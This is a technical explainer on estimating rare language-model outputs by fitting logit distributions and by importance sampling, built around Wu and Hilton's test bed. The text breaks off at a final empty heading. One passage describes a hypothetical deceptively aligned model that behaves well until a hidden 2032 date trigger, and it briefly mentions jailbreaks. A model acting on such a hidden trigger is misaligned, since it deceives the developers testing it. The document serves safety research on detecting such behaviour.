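# Estimating rare language model outputs by fitting logit distributions under independence assumptions

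## What is being estimated, and why is ordinary sampling not enough?

A language model takes a piece of text and gives a score to every word or word fragment that could come next. Some outputs are so rare that no practical number of test runs will contain even one. Low probability estimation is the problem of estimating the probability of such an output, and of distinguishing one in a million from one in a billion. One family of methods runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a simple probability distribution to the scores (or to the internal values from which the model computes them), and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region where the rare output would occur. Because nobody has observed that region, the accuracy of the estimate depends on an assumption about it, usually that a score follows a normal distribution or that two or more quantities vary independently.

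Probabilities this small matter for safety partly because models receive so many messages. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion a day. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that at that scale, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million could still occur thousands of times daily. Small probabilities also matter because of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in training or testing and the inputs in actual use. A kind of input that made up a billionth of the test data can become common once people look for it, as they do when they write jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safety training).

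### From input text to logits

The models are transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each input token with a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a series of layers. Each layer adds to each vector a term computed from that vector and the ones at earlier positions, so after the final layer the vector at the last position can carry information from the whole input. Here, *activation* means that last vector after a final rescaling step.

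One multiplication remains. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one column per vocabulary token, and multiplying the activation $v$ by it gives one number per token:

$$\text{logits} = v\,W_U$$

A token's logit is its score as the next token. With an activation of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, $W_U$ has about 24.7 million entries, but the operation is simple: each logit is a weighted sum of the same 512 numbers. The layers below are nonlinear and much harder to analyse. (Some authors start a step earlier. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, write the logits as $\text{LayerNorm}(a)\,W_U$, where $a$ is the vector before the rescaling.)

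Chat systems commonly turn the logits into probabilities and sample the next token from them. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the sampling favours tokens with high logits. At temperature 0, the model always outputs the token with the highest logit, so the same input always gives the same output.

### The estimation task

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, formulated the task that the estimators in this literature address. They did the work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that studies the theory of AI alignment. Take a model $M$ at temperature 0, an input distribution $\mathcal{D}$ from which anyone can draw random inputs $x$, and a target token $t$. The quantity to estimate is

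$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[M(x)=t]\;=\;\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[M_t(x)>M_i(x)\ \text{for all } i\neq t],$$

where $M_i(x)$ is the logit of token $i$ on input $x$. If the target token is "tree", the example that Hilton (2025) uses in his talk *Low probability estimation*, the question is how often a random input makes "tree" the top-scoring continuation. It helps to compress the condition into one number, the logit difference: the target's logit minus the highest logit among all the other tokens. The model outputs the target when the logit difference is positive.

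This probability depends on both the model and the input distribution. A token that almost never follows a string of hexadecimal digits may be common after English prose, so an output is rare only relative to a particular input distribution.

In this definition, only the input is random. Much of the work published in 2026 instead fixes the prompt and studies the randomness in the model's own sampling. For example, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often that sampling leads to a bad continuation. The two problems are close in principle, because the random numbers used in sampling can be counted as part of the input, as Hilton remarked in answer to an audience question. In practice, researchers have used different methods for them, and a result on one doesn't automatically carry over to the other.

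The problem can be generalised by replacing "the output is token $t$" with any yes-or-no property of the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of buggy code, which one could formalise by asking a second model whether the output contains bugs. Their experiments use only single tokens. They concede that this is unrealistic, because anyone worried about one particular token could filter it out. The practical advantage of using single tokens is that, for small models, one can find the true probability by brute force.

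### Naive sampling, and a test bed where it fails

The obvious method, naive sampling, is to draw $n$ random inputs, run the model on each, and report the fraction that produced the target. For an event of probability $p$, this gives $np$ hits on average and a typical relative error of about $1/\sqrt{np}$. Liu and colleagues say that an event near $10^{-5}$ requires around a million samples, which gives about ten hits and still leaves an error of roughly a third. The same precision at $10^{-9}$ takes ten billion runs. A sample with no hits gives an estimate of zero, which is equally compatible with $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-20}$.

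Wu and Hilton designed their experiments around this failure. They used three small transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers, all with 512-number activations and the 48,262-token vocabulary, trained on web text and program code. They defined eight input distributions, each of which draws the token at every position independently of the others, so even the English inputs are strings of unrelated words. The *hex* distribution consists of 33 tokens containing only hexadecimal characters, weighted by how often each token occurs in long random hexadecimal strings. The *icl* (in-context learning) distribution has a fixed template of the form "A for _ R for _ C for _", with a random word or fragment starting with the right letter in each blank and a random letter near the end; the fixed letters spell ARCTHEORY. Three of the other six distributions imitate Python code, and the rest consist of shouted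 text in capitals, English words and Spanish words. Wu and Hilton used *hex* and the three Python distributions while developing their methods, and kept the other four back until the methods were final.

The reference probabilities come from running each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs per distribution. For each model and distribution, the targets are 256 tokens chosen at random from those with a measured probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. The *hex* distribution had only 159 such tokens on the 2-layer model and 135 on the 4-layer model, so all of them were used. There are 5,926 targets in total. An estimator has to recover the reference probability within about $2^{16}$ (65,536) model calls.

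The table works out what naive sampling would see on that budget, and how solid the reference probabilities are.

| True probability | Average hits in $2^{16}$ runs | Chance of at least one hit | Average hits in $2^{32}$ runs | Relative standard error of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.66 | 48% | 42,950 | 0.5% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.066 | 6.3% | 4,295 | 1.5% |
| $10^{-7}$ | 0.0066 | 0.65% | 429 | 4.8% |
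| $10^{-8}$ | 0.00066 | 0.066% | 43 | 15% |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.000066 | 0.0066% | 4.3 | 48% |

Wu and Hilton say they chose the budget so that naive sampling would almost never return anything but zero. This is true for target probabilities of about $10^{-6}$ or less. At the top of the range, the chance of a nonzero estimate is close to one half, but a hit doesn't help much because the smallest nonzero estimate that 65,536 runs can produce is $1.5\times10^{-5}$, which is above every target in the test. They therefore replace naive sampling with a baseline that outputs the best single constant for all targets.

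Parulekar and Liu, who reuse this test bed, point out that at $10^{-9}$ the reference value rests on about four expected hits, so its standard error is about 48%. Even an accurate estimator could therefore miss the reference value by a factor of 1.5. The estimators' errors on rare targets are often a factor of ten or more, so the comparison is still useful, but small differences between methods at the lowest probabilities don't mean much.

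The budgets are only roughly equal. One method, described below, uses 50% more model calls. Methods that search for inputs also have to run a new search for each target, while a method that only needs ordinary samples can collect them once and use them for all 256 targets.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gets more hits by changing the inputs. Write $p(x)$ for the probability of input $x$ under the specified distribution. Choose another distribution $q$ under which the target comes up often, draw the inputs from $q$, and weight every hit by $p(x)/q(x)$ to undo the change:

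$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t]\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[M(x)=t]\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the model outputs the target and 0 otherwise. The identity is exact because the factors of $q(x)$ cancel when the right-hand side is written as a sum over inputs.

Suppose, for example, that a model outputs "tree" exactly when the last input token is "oak", and that $p$ puts "oak" there one time in a million. Let $q$ be the same distribution except that it puts "oak" there half the time. About half the runs sampled from $q$ then output "tree". Each of these counts for $10^{-6}/0.5 = 2\times10^{-6}$, so the average over all runs is about $10^{-6}$, which is the true probability. A hundred runs estimate the probability to within about 10%, while naive sampling would need a hundred million runs for the same accuracy.

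The hard part is finding $q$. It must give nonzero probability to every input on which the event can occur. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) states this condition and gives a formula for the best $q$. For a rare event, the best $q$ is $p$ restricted to the inputs that trigger the event and rescaled to sum to 1. Every weight then equals the probability being estimated, so the estimate has no error. But the rescaling requires knowing that probability, so practical methods have to approximate the best $q$.

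If the approximation $q$ concentrates on a few ways of producing the target and neglects others that are more likely under $p$, most runs give an estimate that is too low, with no sign of the error. Very rarely, a run samples a neglected input, which gets an enormous weight. Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage. The estimator is still unbiased, meaning that its average over infinitely many repetitions is correct, but that doesn't make a single run reliable.

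Wu and Hilton tested two versions of importance sampling. The simpler one, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), adjusts the odds of each input token separately. The other, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS), makes $q(x)$ proportional to $p(x)\exp(M_t(x)/T)$, so that an input becomes more likely as the target's logit on the whole input rises. The constant $T$ sets how steeply. MHIS can't sample from this $q$ directly, so it takes a random walk through the space of inputs. At each step it proposes replacing one token, then accepts or rejects the replacement by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to $q$. MHIS is the method that exceeds the common budget. It makes $1.5\times2^{16}$ model calls and discards the first third because the walk is still settling down.

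When a good $q$ is available, importance sampling can reduce computation, including on much larger problems than this test bed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that, for harmful answers to fixed prompts, importance sampling with 1,000 samples mostly agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000. Yang and colleagues report that computation fell by an average factor of more than 800 for events with probabilities from $10^{-7}$ down to $10^{-9}$, after counting the computation used to construct $q$.

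### Estimating without an example

Importance sampling still has to produce the rare output. If none of the inputs drawn from $q$ triggers the target, every term in the average is zero and so is the estimate, as with naive sampling. Parulekar and Liu found that ITGIS and MHIS often gave estimates of zero on the rarest targets. A better search might fix that for small transformers and single tokens, but in other cases it is much less clear that any search would succeed.

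Hilton describes a hypothetical model that estimates the current year from the documents in its input, behaves as its developers intended for any year before 2032, and does something entirely different from 2032 on. This is a simple case of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while its inputs look like training or testing. To catch it by search, a tester has to write an input that looks like it comes from 2032 or later. Changing the dates on old newspaper articles probably won't work, because the rest of the text would be inconsistent with the new dates, and the tester doesn't know who will be president. In other cases, such as those built on cryptographic hash functions, finding a triggering input is infeasible by design.

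An estimator that needs no triggering input would make the tester's job easier. The tester could randomise the president's name and all the other unknown details instead of writing one convincing document. The resulting distribution would contain a convincing document somewhere, however improbable, and the estimated probability would then have to be noticeably above zero. Nobody has demonstrated this on a model with a hidden trigger of this kind.

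Wu and Hilton tried to build such an estimator with activation extrapolation. It fits a distribution to the activations or logits from ordinary samples, none of which needs to contain the target, and then computes the target's probability under that distribution. On their test bed, it was less accurate overall than importance sampling. They remain interested in it for cases where search fails, and because it might be useful in training. If an estimate is a differentiable function of the model's weights, developers can adjust the weights to lower it. With importance sampling, this means finding inputs that cause the bad output and training on them, which ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* notes is essentially adversarial training, already a standard technique. Training with activation extrapolation would be a new technique, because it doesn't use inputs that cause the bad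 output.

The reweighting identity guarantees that importance sampling converges on the true probability as the number of samples grows, provided that $q$ covers the event. Activation extrapolation lacks this guarantee because it converges on the probability under the fitted distribution. If the assumption behind the fit is wrong, taking more samples will not remove the resulting error.

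## How does a Gaussian fit to the logit difference give a tail probability?

The simplest form of activation extrapolation is to assume that the logit difference, a single number for each input, follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution over random inputs. Wu and Hilton named this method Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) and included it as a baseline for more elaborate estimators. A normal distribution is determined by its mean and standard deviation, both of which can be estimated from ordinary samples. These two numbers give the probability of any range of values, including ranges far beyond any value in the sample.

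### From samples to a probability

GLD starts by running the model on $n$ random inputs and recording, for each input $x$, the logit difference

$$\Delta_t(x)=M_t(x)-\max_{i\neq t}M_i(x).$$

It then takes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the recorded values. For a rare target $\mu$ lies well below zero, because the target usually loses to some other token by a wide margin. The estimate is the probability that a normal variable with this mean and standard deviation comes out positive:

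$$\Pr[\Delta_t>0]\;\approx\;Q(z),\qquad z=\frac{-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad Q(z)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\int_z^\infty e^{-u^2/2}\,du$$

Here $z$ is the number of standard deviations between the mean and zero, and $Q(z)$ is the chance that a normal variable is more than $z$ standard deviations above its mean. Suppose the logit for "tree" is on average 12 below the largest other logit, and the difference has a standard deviation of 2.4. Then $z=5$ and the estimate is $2.9\times10^{-7}$, even though $2^{16}$ sampled runs would almost certainly not produce "tree" even once.

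The formula for $\Delta_t$ above differs slightly from the one in ARC's summary of the work and in Wu (2025), *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*. Both take the maximum over all tokens, including the target, so the difference is never positive and is exactly zero when the model outputs the target. Parulekar and Liu take the maximum over only the other tokens, which is the sensible definition. The slip is harmless in practice for rare targets, because both versions give the same value whenever the model outputs another token. A sample in which the model never outputs the target therefore gives the same $\mu$ and $\sigma$ under either definition.

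GLD takes little compute. On any input, every token except the one with the highest logit has that logit as its highest competitor, so one run of the model gives a logit difference for all 48,262 tokens. A program only needs to keep a running mean and variance for each token of interest. GLD also works for any input distribution that one can sample from, as ARC points out, while the simpler importance sampling method (ITGIS) requires independent input tokens.

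### The formula that Wu and Hilton actually used

In the experiments, the estimate was not $Q(z)$ but

$$\exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{a\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}\right)^2+b\right)+c,$$

with four adjustable parameters $a$, $b$, $c$ and $\epsilon$. This looks arbitrary, but it follows the normal density, the height of the bell curve. At $z$ standard deviations from the mean, the standard density is

$$\varphi(z)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-z^2/2}.$$

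Far from the mean, the tail probability $Q(z)$ is close to $\varphi(z)/z$. As $Q(z)$ falls from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-9}$, the ratio $Q(z)/\varphi(z)$ falls only from 0.22 to 0.16, so a constant multiple of the density approximates the tail well. With $a=1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$, $b\approx-2.6$ and $\epsilon=c=0$, the formula matches $Q(z)$ to within about 17% over the whole range of the test bed.

Those would be the right values if every logit difference were normal. For each input distribution, Wu and Hilton instead chose the four values that gave the lowest error across its target tokens, and computing that error requires the reference probabilities. GLD's reported scores therefore depend on the $2^{32}$ runs behind the reference probabilities as well as on extrapolation from $2^{16}$ samples. A tester facing a new rare output wouldn't have those $2^{32}$ runs.

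How much help this gives depends on the parameter:

- $a$ rescales every $z$. Lowering it from 0.71 to 0.64 has the same effect as raising every standard deviation by 10%, so a fitted $a$ can correct for tails that are, on average over the tokens, fatter or thinner than normal.
- $b$ multiplies the first term by the same factor for every token.
- $\epsilon$ keeps $\mu/(\sigma+\epsilon)$ from becoming huge for a token whose logit difference barely varies.
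- $c$ puts a floor under every estimate.

None of the fit's parameters can correct an error that differs from token to token, but the fit can reproduce any constant estimate if $b$ is so negative that only $c$ is left. On the tokens used for the fit, GLD therefore can't do worse than the best single constant, so it is a weak result that GLD did only "barely better" than that constant, as ARC reports. The fit also gives GLD information about the range of the answers, because Wu and Hilton chose only targets with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$.

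But this gives GLD little unfair advantage over the other methods. Before scoring estimates, Wu and Hilton apply a correction $x\mapsto ax^c+b$, whose constants are also fitted to the reference probabilities. If $x=\exp(-(\mu/(\sigma+\epsilon))^2)$, GLD's formula is $e^b x^{a^2}+c$, which has the same form, with $\epsilon$ as the only extra parameter. Parulekar and Liu object to the correction because it needs ground truth that would be unavailable in deployment, and the same objection applies to GLD's own parameters. Their comparison of estimators without the correction doesn't include GLD, so it doesn't show how GLD would perform without fitting to ground truth.

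### Small errors in the spread become large errors in the probability

Leave the fitted parameters aside and take the plain estimate $Q(z)$. Because $z$ enters through $e^{-z^2/2}$, a small relative error in $\sigma$ turns into a large relative error in the probability. In the "tree" example, with $z=5$, overstating the standard deviation by 10% gives $z=4.55$ and an estimate of $2.7\times10^{-6}$, which is 9.6 times too high. Understating it by 10% gives $1.4\times10^{-8}$, about 21 times too low. The further out the event, the worse this gets:

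| True probability | Standard deviations from the mean | $\sigma$ overstated by 10%: estimate too high by | $\sigma$ understated by 10%: estimate too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 4.26 | 5.3 times | 9.3 times |
| $10^{-6}$ | 4.75 | 7.8 times | 16 times |
| $10^{-7}$ | 5.20 | 11 times | 26 times |
| $10^{-8}$ | 5.61 | 17 times | 44 times |
| $10^{-9}$ | 6.00 | 25 times | 75 times |

An error in the mean matters less. At $z=5$, overestimating the mean by a tenth of a standard deviation raises the estimated tail probability by a factor of about 1.7.

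If the logit difference were normal, 65,536 samples would be enough to estimate both parameters precisely. The standard error would be 0.4% of $\sigma$ for the mean and 0.3% for the standard deviation. At $z=5$, errors of that size change the estimated tail probability by about 2% and 7%, respectively. Errors of a factor of ten or more must therefore come from the shape of the distribution, not from sampling noise in $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

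The sample also contains very little information about the shape of the upper tail. A normal variable exceeds its mean by 4.2 standard deviations about once in $2^{16}$ draws. A target with a probability of $10^{-5}$ lies just beyond that point, and one with a probability of $10^{-9}$ lies at 6 standard deviations, where there are no data. The few large values in the sample have little influence on the fit. For a normal variable, draws more than 3 standard deviations above the mean account for only about 1.5% of the variance. Half of the variance comes from draws below the mean, which are inputs on which the target is even further than usual from being the output. GLD's estimate of the extreme upper tail therefore depends almost entirely on the middle and lower half of the distribution.

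### Why the logit difference need not be normal

One reason for doubt is the maximum in the definition. The logit difference is the smallest of 48,261 pairwise differences, one between the target and each other token:

$$\Delta_t(x)=\min_{i\neq t}\,\bigl(M_t(x)-M_i(x)\bigr)$$

Logits are weighted sums of the activation's numbers, so if the activation followed a joint normal distribution, the difference between any two logits would be exactly normal. The smallest of these differences generally would not be, because taking a minimum does not preserve the normal shape.

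The error of the normal fit can be calculated in an artificial case where all 48,262 logits are independent draws from the same normal distribution. By symmetry, each token has the highest logit with probability 1 in 48,262, or $2.07\times10^{-5}$. The highest of the other 48,261 logits averages about 4.22 standard deviations above the common mean, with a standard deviation of only 0.28. A normal fit to the difference between the target's logit and this maximum has $z\approx4.06$ and gives $2.4\times10^{-5}$, which is only about 16% too high. The error is small because the maximum of so many similar, independent logits varies little, and nearly all the variation in the difference comes from the target's logit, which is normal.

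So taking a maximum over many tokens doesn't by itself make the Gaussian fit poor. But a trained model's logits are neither independent nor identically distributed. The non-target token with the highest logit can be a closing bracket for one kind of input and a common word for another. The target's own logit can also shift with the kind of input. The logit difference is then a mixture of distributions with different means and spreads, which can have almost any shape.

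The logit difference could have the same mean and standard deviation as before but be lopsided. Skewness measures this, and is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive when the upper tail is longer. A gamma distribution (a standard lopsided distribution) with a skewness of 0.1 would be hard to tell from a symmetric one in a histogram. If the logit difference followed that distribution, its probability of exceeding the mean by 5 standard deviations would be $1.6\times10^{-6}$, so GLD's $2.9\times10^{-7}$ would be too low by a factor of nearly 6. If the distribution were flipped so that the lower tail was longer, GLD's estimate would be too high by a factor of 13. A sample of $2^{16}$ is large enough to detect this much skewness, but GLD doesn't measure it, and correcting for it would still leave the finer details of the tail unknown.

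Heavy tails, where extreme values are more common than under a normal distribution with the same spread, can cause larger errors while changing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ less. Suppose the logit difference has mean $-5$ and standard deviation 1 on most inputs, but one input in a thousand is of a kind with the same mean and twice the standard deviation. The true probability of a positive value rises to $6.5\times10^{-6}$, nearly all of it from the unusual inputs. The overall standard deviation rises by only 0.15%, so GLD still gives about $3.0\times10^{-7}$, which is 22 times too low. About 66 of the 65,536 sampled inputs would be of the unusual kind.

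A heavy tail can also make GLD overestimate the probability, if it is on the lower side. Suppose the logit difference follows the same normal distribution on 99% of inputs, with mean $-5$ and standard deviation 1, but centres on $-10$ on the remaining 1%, where the target is exceptionally unlikely. These inputs contribute practically nothing to the probability of a positive value, but they raise the overall standard deviation by 12%. Since a normal curve is symmetric, GLD widens the upper tail as well, and its estimate is about 11 times too high.

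### Evidence that real activations are not Gaussian

These examples are constructed, and the evidence from the actual models is less direct because it mostly concerns the activations rather than the logit difference. Wu describes the activations in these experiments as "highly non-Gaussian", especially for input distributions with a small number of possible values. He gave this as the reason another approach he and Hilton had explored, which carries estimated means and covariances through the network layer by layer, failed. He also tried a Gaussian in the other activation extrapolation method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), which splits real activations into two parts and recombines them. Replacing one of the parts with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance can give an estimate above zero even when none of the recombined activations comes close to producing the target, but it made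 the method less accurate.

Parulekar and Liu give the clearest evidence that overly thin tails can make estimates far too low. Their estimator samples artificial activations from a fitted distribution and gradually moves towards activations that would produce the target token. They tested it on the 2-layer model, with 12 target tokens for each of three input distributions. When the fitted distribution was Gaussian, the estimates for 11 of the 12 *hex* tokens (92%) were at least a thousand times too low. With a sufficiently heavy-tailed distribution, essentially none were. The choice made little difference on *colon* (one of the Python distributions) and *english*.

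This tests a Gaussian for all 512 coordinates of the activation, with one run per token. A logit difference could be closer to normal than those coordinates are, for instance if the logit were a sum of many small independent contributions. Still, the contrast between *hex* and the other two suggests that whether a Gaussian is good enough depends heavily on the input distribution, and a tester couldn't tell from GLD's two parameters that they had picked a distribution for which it isn't.

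GLD has a more basic limitation, which a better-shaped curve wouldn't remove. Two models could behave identically except that one has a hidden trigger, present in one input in a billion, that makes it output the target. A sample of 65,536 inputs will almost certainly miss the trigger, so both models would produce the same logit differences on it, and GLD would fit the same $\mu$ and $\sigma$ and give the same estimate. The models' weights differ, but GLD doesn't analyse the weights. Wu concedes that methods of this kind, which model only the very end of the network, give up whatever could be gained from analysing earlier layers. GLD can find a rare output only if the model's ordinary behaviour already varies in the direction of that output, by roughly the amount a normal curve implies.

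## When is a logit a sum of independent contributions from the input tokens?

A normal curve would be a sensible model for a logit if every input token added its own small amount, whatever the other tokens were. That requires two things. The input distribution has to draw the tokens at different positions independently, so that $p(x)=p_1(x_1)\cdots p_k(x_k)$ for an input of $k$ tokens. And the logit has to be additive across positions:

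$$M_t(x)=c_0+\sum_{i=1}^{k}c_i(x_i)$$

Here $c_i(x_i)$ is the contribution of token $x_i$ at position $i$. It can be any function of the token and can differ between positions, but it can't depend on the other tokens.

Token independence holds exactly in the test bed, where inputs are 21 to 34 tokens long. Wu and Hilton suggest that later work could instead draw inputs from a separate generative model. Additivity is a property of the network, so choosing the inputs can't guarantee it.

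### Why sums of independent terms look normal near the mean

When both conditions hold, the distribution of the logit follows from the distributions of the separate contributions. For a random quantity $S$, define

$$K(\theta)=\ln\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\theta S}\right]=\kappa_1\theta+\frac{\kappa_2}{2!}\theta^2+\frac{\kappa_3}{3!}\theta^3+\cdots$$

The coefficients $\kappa_1,\kappa_2,\dots$ are the cumulants of $S$. The first is the mean and the second is the variance. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth reflects how heavy the tails are. For a normal distribution, all cumulants beyond the second are zero.

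For independent $X$ and $Y$, the expectation of $e^{\theta(X+Y)}$ is the product of the expectations of $e^{\theta X}$ and $e^{\theta Y}$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each cumulant of $X+Y$ is the cumulant of $X$ plus that of $Y$. (The same rule is useful inside a network, for methods that carry cumulants from layer to layer.)

With $k$ similar positions, every cumulant is therefore proportional to $k$. The skewness, $\kappa_3/\kappa_2^{3/2}$, shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$, and the excess kurtosis, $\kappa_4/\kappa_2^2$, shrinks like $1/k$. By the central limit theorem, the sum, measured in standard deviations from its mean, approaches a normal variable as long as no single position dominates. If the last token alone decides the logit, adding more positions doesn't bring the logit's distribution any closer to normal.

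The theorem describes a fixed number of standard deviations from the mean as the number of terms grows. Cramér (1938), in *On a new limit theorem in probability theory*, studied what happens when the threshold moves outwards as well. His interest came from insurance, where the sum is a company's total claims and it matters how wrong the normal approximation is for a very bad year. For $n$ independent terms with the same distribution, he showed that the true tail probability and the normal one agree in the limit if the threshold, in standard deviations, grows more slowly than $n^{1/6}$. Beyond that, if the terms are skewed, the ratio of the two goes to infinity or to zero, depending on the direction of the skew. To leading order, the ratio at $x$ standard deviations is

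$$\frac{\text{true tail}}{\text{normal tail}}\approx e^{\gamma x^3/6},$$

where $\gamma$ is the skewness of the sum. The sixth root grows very slowly: it is 1.8 for 30 terms and only 10 for a million. These results assume that $\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta S}]$ is finite for small $\theta$, which is automatic here because a finite vocabulary can only produce a finite set of contributions.

### An illustration: 30 independent tokens

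In an invented model, each of 30 positions independently adds 1 to a score with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and the model outputs the target token when the score is 15 or more. The score is exactly a sum of independent contributions. It has a binomial distribution with mean 3, variance 2.7 and standard deviation 1.64.

The table compares exact probabilities with those from a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance as the score. Because the score is a whole number, the normal calculation starts half a unit below each threshold (a continuity correction).

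| Score at least | Exact probability | Normal fit | Error of the normal fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.175 | 0.181 | 3% too high |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 0.0031 | 2.5 times too low |
| 10 | $4.5\times10^{-4}$ | $3.8\times10^{-5}$ | 12 times too low |
| 12 | $1.5\times10^{-5}$ | $1.2\times10^{-7}$ | 130 times too low |
| 15 | $3.6\times10^{-8}$ | $1.3\times10^{-12}$ | 28,000 times too low |

The normal fit gives about 1.3 in a trillion for an event whose probability is about 3.6 in 100 million. The independence assumption holds, and more samples wouldn't improve the fit because its mean and variance are already exact. A sample of 65,536 inputs would typically contain about one score of 12 or more, so it would give no direct evidence about how often scores reach 15.

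Correcting for skewness alone doesn't work either. The skewness is 0.49 and the threshold is 7 standard deviations out, so the leading-order correction multiplies the normal estimate by about $1.2\times10^{12}$. The result is 1.6, which isn't a probability. Cramér's full formula has further terms in the exponent, and with so few positions they are as large as the first. More positions help, but slowly. With 5,000 such positions, the normal curve would still be too low by a factor of two at 5 standard deviations.

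### Exponential tilting and the saddlepoint approximation

One can keep the independence assumption and drop the normal tail. Exponential tilting multiplies the probability of each value $s$ of the sum by $e^{\theta s}$ and rescales the result to add up to 1. A positive $\theta$ makes large sums more common. Undoing the change gives an exact identity:

$$\Pr[S\ge s]=e^{K(\theta)-\theta s}\;\mathbb{E}_\theta\!\left[e^{-\theta(S-s)}\,\mathbb{1}[S\ge s]\right],$$

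where $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ is the average under the tilted distribution. Cramér used this transformation, which he credits to the actuary Fredrik Esscher, to prove his theorem. The trick is to choose $\theta$ so that the tilted mean, $K'(\theta)$, equals the threshold. The rare event then lies at the centre of the tilted distribution, where the normal approximation is reliable.

In the illustration, this means raising the expected score from 3 to 15, so each position must add 1 with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1. The odds go from 1:9 to 1:1, hence $e^\theta=9$. The calculation has two parts:

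- The factor in front is $e^{K(\theta)-15\theta}=1.8^{30}/9^{15}\approx2.2\times10^{-7}$.
- Under the tilted distribution the variance is 7.5, so a normal curve gives a score of exactly 15 a probability of about $1/\sqrt{2\pi\times7.5}=0.146$. Nearby scores are about as likely, but a score of 16 counts for only 1/9 as much, 17 for 1/81, and so on. Adding these up multiplies 0.146 by 9/8, which gives 0.164.

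The product is about $3.6\times10^{-8}$, within 2% of the exact answer. Written for any sum of whole numbers, this is the saddlepoint approximation:

$$\Pr[S\ge s]\approx\frac{e^{K(\theta)-\theta s}}{(1-e^{-\theta})\sqrt{2\pi K''(\theta)}},\qquad K'(\theta)=s$$

For a continuous sum, $\theta$ replaces $1-e^{-\theta}$. This simple version is accurate only well away from the mean, but a standard refinement is within half a percent at every threshold in the table.

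The formula needs $K(\theta)$, which is a sum over positions because the score is additive, so each position's term can be estimated separately. In 65,536 samples, every position adds 1 about 6,550 times. Estimating the 30 frequencies separately and combining them would give the tail probability to within about 3%. No sampled input needs to come close to triggering the target, because the estimate combines events that are each common but never occurred together in the sample. Estimating $K(\theta)$ from samples of the total score would fail, because the average of $9^S$ is about 46 million and nearly all of it comes from scores around 15, which the sample doesn't contain.

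The estimate also depends heavily on the tokens being independent. Suppose one input in a thousand is about a topic that raises each position's probability of adding 1 to 0.5. Averaged over all inputs, that probability rises only from 0.1 to 0.1004, so the position-by-position estimate stays near $4\times10^{-8}$. But the true probability of a score of 15 or more is about $6\times10^{-4}$, roughly 15,000 times higher. Tokens in ordinary text would be dependent in the same way, because ordinary text has topics.

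### ITGIS: tilting the inputs themselves

None of Wu and Hilton's four methods uses the saddlepoint formula, but ITGIS, the simpler of their importance sampling methods, uses the same tilting. Instead of calculating with a tilted distribution, it draws inputs from one and runs the model on them. Its sampling distribution is $q(x)=q_1(x_1)\cdots q_k(x_k)$, with

$$q_i(x_i)\propto p_i(x_i)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{s_i(x_i)}{T}\right),\qquad s_i(x_i)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim q}\!\left[\nabla_{x'}M_t(x')\right]_{i,x_i}$$

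The score $s_i(x_i)$ estimates how much token $x_i$ at position $i$ adds to the target's logit. ITGIS represents each input token as a list of 48,262 numbers, one per vocabulary entry, with a 1 for the token that is present and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the target's logit with respect to these numbers gives a linear estimate of how the logit would change if any other token stood at that position. One backward pass through the network produces these estimates for every token at every position.

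If the logit were linear in this representation, the gradient would be the same for every input and would give the contributions $c_i$, up to a constant that cancels when $q_i$ is normalised. ITGIS would then be exponential tilting with $\theta=1/T$. In a real network the gradient varies between inputs, so ITGIS averages it over inputs drawn from $q$.

The definition is circular because $q$ depends on the scores and the scores depend on $q$. The algorithm starts with all scores at zero, which makes $q$ equal to the original distribution. It then draws 256 batches of 256 inputs each. After each batch, it averages the gradients, updates the scores and computes a new $q$ for the next batch. The scores are a running average that gives each batch 0.9 times the weight of the one after it. Each batch also yields an importance sampling estimate, and the final output is the mean of these estimates.

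The temperature $T$ (unrelated to the model's own sampling temperature, which is 0 here) sets how strongly a token's score affects its weight. For each model and input distribution, Wu and Hilton tried nine values between 0.2 and 5 and picked the one that worked best on 100 somewhat more common tokens, with probabilities from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$. For *icl* on the 2-layer model they chose 0.30, at which one more point of score multiplies a token's weight by 28. For *hex* on the 4-layer model they chose 5, the top of the range, at which one more point adds only 22%. The additive scores were probably a poor guide in that case, although the search was coarse.

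In the illustration with 30 tokens, $T=0.455$ gives the ideal tilt. More than half of the sampled inputs would then trigger the target, and estimating its probability to within 10% would take about 460 runs, compared with 2.8 billion for naive sampling.

### What happens when the additive model is wrong

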